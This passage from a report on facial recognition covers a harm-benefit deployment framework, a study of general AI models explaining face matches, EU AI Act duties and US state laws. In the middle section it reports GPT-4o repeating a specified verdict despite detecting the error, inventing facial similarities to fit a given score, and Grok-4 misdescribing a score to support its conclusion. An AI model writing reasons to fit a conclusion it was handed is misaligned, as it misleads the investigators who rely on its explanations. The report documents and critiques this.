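They tried the framework on three cases based on real deployments:

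| Case | Reliability | Chance of appearing | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street trials by London's Metropolitan Police | 0.85 | 0.3 | Deploy only if the people on the watchlist threaten lives |
| Search for an escaped terrorism suspect in London | 0.9 | 0.75 | Deploy, even in busy stations |
| Danish football stadium looking for banned fans | 0.95 | 0.3 | Do not deploy |

The stadium had the most reliable system, but it was the only case where the framework's recommendation was against deployment. The framework's lowest level of harm covers murder, kidnapping and missing people, and banned fans fall below that level, however well the system recognises them. This is the framework's main advantage over a score, because greater accuracy cannot make up for a weak reason to use the system.

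The police trials show how hard it is to supply the framework's inputs. In Romford in February 2019, cameras scanned 10,100 people in under seven hours, and the system returned 13 matches, which led to three arrests. The published information did not include how dangerous the people on the watchlist were, so the framework could give only a conditional answer. Negri and colleagues also rated the trials' privacy loss at the lowest level, which they describe as scanning tens to hundreds of people an hour. But the Romford cameras scanned about 1,500 an hour, and a higher rating could reverse the framework's recommendation.

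The formula also handles errors badly because it uses reliability as an exponent, which makes the effect of reliability depend on the units of harm. If the harm is 16, lowering *r* from 1 to 0.75 cuts *h*ʳ from 16 to 8, as it should. If someone measures the same harm on a smaller scale as 1/16, the same change raises *h*ʳ from 1/16 to 1/8, so a worse system looks easier to justify.

A more serious problem is that Negri and colleagues count false matches only as a reduction in the system's benefit. They mention that a false match could lead to a wrongful arrest, but they count only privacy loss as a harm, so the comparison leaves out the arrested person's time in jail. A better version would multiply the expected number of false stops by the harm from each and add the result to the privacy loss.

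Negri and colleagues describe the framework as a simple support tool and want to refine it by surveying the public. Even in this form, unlike a similarity score, it requires officials to state what harm they hope to prevent.

### When a general model explains a match

A chatbot that can look at images can also explain a face match in words. In *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models*, Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps by comparing general models with specialised facial recognition systems, including the open-source AdaFace.

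The specialised systems were far better at recognising faces. On one large set of photographs, at a threshold that let through one false match in 10,000, AdaFace recognised 99.3% of the pairs that showed the same person. The best general model in that test recognised 50.2%.

The researchers then gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 200 pairs of news photographs, half of which AdaFace had got wrong. They used three prompts for each pair. In one, they gave AdaFace's score and verdict and asked GPT-4o to explain why the verdict was right. In another, they gave a score from an unnamed system and asked for an explanation. In the third, they asked only whether the two photographs showed the same person.

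| What the prompt included | Wrong non-matches corrected | Wrong matches corrected |
|---|---|---|
| AdaFace's score and verdict | 10 of 50 | 6 of 50 |
| A score only | 38 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| Neither | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

GPT-4o classified all 100 of the other pairs correctly with every prompt. So it could detect AdaFace's mistakes, but it repeated 84 of the 100 when the prompt specified the conclusion. For many of the false matches, it described differences between the faces and still classified them as the same person.

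GPT-4o's perfect result with the neutral prompt probably exaggerates its ability. Some of AdaFace's errors came from badly cropped photographs, which are fairly easy to spot, and GPT-4o may have seen these public photographs during training.

A second test used harder images. The researchers picked 2,000 same-person pairs with low AdaFace scores and 2,000 different-person pairs with high ones:

| | Same person, right | Different people, right | All pairs, right |
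|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFace | 84.0% | 0% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.7% | 68.3% | 74.5% |
| Grok-4 | 91.3% | 25.9% | 58.6% |

Sony and colleagues report that GPT-4o got 78.8% right, but this figure excludes 221 pairs it refused to judge. The comparison also puts AdaFace at a large disadvantage, because the researchers chose pairs that AdaFace had scored badly, and it did worse than chance on them.

Police could not choose pairs this way, because they don't know which high-scoring pairs show different people. Suppose AdaFace declares 100 matches and 90 are right. If GPT-4o made the final decision and performed as it did on the hard pairs, it would catch about seven of the ten false matches but reject about 17 of the 90 true ones. The share of correct decisions would fall from 90% to about 79%. GPT-4o would probably do better on easier pairs, but it could still lower accuracy. Combining the general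 models' scores with AdaFace's on a broader set of 24,489 pairs did not improve the results.

Both general models are now old, and newer ones may recognise faces better. The effect of the prompt matters more here, because it bears on how far a model's verbal reasons can be trusted. In one false match, AdaFace gave two different people a score of 0.7915. When the prompt included that score, GPT-4o described their jawlines and noses as closely aligned. With the neutral prompt, it cited the same features as evidence that they were different people.

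A detective who reads that two noses have the same shape can check this by looking at the photographs, but can't check a score of 0.7915 that way. However, a score and a verbal reason look like two pieces of evidence, when the model may have written the reason to fit the score. Grok-4 did the reverse and described a score to fit its conclusion. It correctly concluded that two photographs showed different people, and cited AdaFace's "low similarity score" of 0.2374 in support, although AdaFace had declared that pair a match.

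Sony and colleagues did not test how explanations affect readers. In the experiment described earlier, people trusted longer chatbot explanations more but got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which suggests a risk. Anyone who uses a general model as a second opinion should therefore ask for its judgement before giving it the score, and the same precaution makes sense for human reviewers.

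### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to report accuracy and describe risks, but it does not require a harm score. They must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics they used, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. The Commission's *Article 13* adds that the system's instructions must describe foreseeable circumstances that could put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. The instructions must also include the system's performance for particular groups, when appropriate, and information that helps an organisation interpret the output, where applicable.

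Together, these rules call for something like a profile for a stated use, but a developer can meet them by describing a risk without measuring how often it harms anyone. Irene's answer would also count as a success in the declared accuracy.

Yorke's policy review found that the Act leaves the choice of metric largely to developers. Technical standards should eventually narrow that choice, but they were still incomplete when Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald tried to certify a system that reads emotions from faces (*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, 2026). The system met the reliability and fairness criteria of a private assessment catalogue, but the researchers concluded that such a catalogue could not replace the official standards.

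The Act's preamble, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*, urges developers to present performance figures without "misunderstandings or misleading statements". A vendor that printed "80%" beside a face without explaining the number would struggle to meet that aim.

The European Commission's *Article 14* goes beyond reporting by requiring that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and override it. If a system uses faces or other biometric features to identify people at a distance, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, justifies this rule by the significant consequences of an incorrect match. The safeguard therefore depends on how severe the harm could be, and it applies even when the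 similarity score is high.

Having two people check each face match may help less than hoped. Suppose each person wrongly confirms 30% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 9%. But if they find the same faces difficult, both could confirm up to 30%. The Federation of American Scientists warns that face recognition systems tend to make errors on faces that people also find hard.

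The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A country could therefore drop the rule for law enforcement, where the wrongful arrests described earlier occurred.

Most of these duties do not apply yet, because a 2026 law published on EUR-Lex postponed them:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Limits on live facial recognition by police in public places | 2 February 2025 |
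| Evaluation and incident reports for the most advanced general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Accuracy, instructions and oversight for listed high-risk uses, including biometrics | 2 December 2027 |
| The same for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Most high-risk systems already in use on these later dates are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, so a police force could use an existing system for several more years before the accuracy and oversight rules apply to it.

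Negri and colleagues explain that the limits on live facial recognition already require police to consider how serious, likely and widespread the harm would be without the system, and how using it would affect everyone's rights. Their framework tries to quantify this comparison.

The European Commission's list of duties for general-purpose models includes technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model and a summary of the training data. *Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires providers of the most advanced models to test them, including with deliberate attacks, to reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. Systemic risks are large-scale risks, such as those to public health, safety or fundamental rights, so one claimant's missed deadline would not qualify.

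Of the records these duties require, serious-incident reports come closest to recording actual harm, but a report of one incident can't establish a rate. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the Commission published a reporting template for the most advanced models in November 2025. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. None of these duties requires a chatbot to show its users a confidence score or a harm score.

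### State rules on facial recognition in the United States

U.S. states have moved ahead of Congress in regulating facial recognition. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) still lists testing and validation requirements among the options Congress may consider. Maryland became the 13th state to restrict or set conditions on police use when its law took effect in October 2024, according to the Security Industry Association's *Nation’s Strongest Regulations for Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024). The association, which represents the industry, calls Maryland's law by far the most comprehensive.

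Virginia was the first state to require that its police use only facial recognition systems that NIST has evaluated. The Security Industry Association's *Virginia’s New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022) explains that a system must reach 98% accuracy on relevant tests and perform about equally well across demographic groups. A Virginia General Assembly bill (2022) expresses the accuracy requirement as a percentage of true positives and requires vendors to submit independent assessments annually.

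A true-positive rate measures how often the system finds the right person, so it doesn't limit false matches unless the rule also sets a false match rate. In the earlier example of a million mugshots, finding 98% of suspects instead of 95% would raise the share of returned candidates who are the right person only from 32% to 33%.

Virginia's police agencies must also publish an annual report on the algorithms and databases they use, the number of searches and the types of crime involved. Those figures show how much police use the technology, but not what happens to the people it picks out. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that agencies publish how often matches lead to arrests and how often the identifications are wrong. The public could combine those figures with the number of searches to begin to estimate how often a search leads to the arrest of the wrong person.
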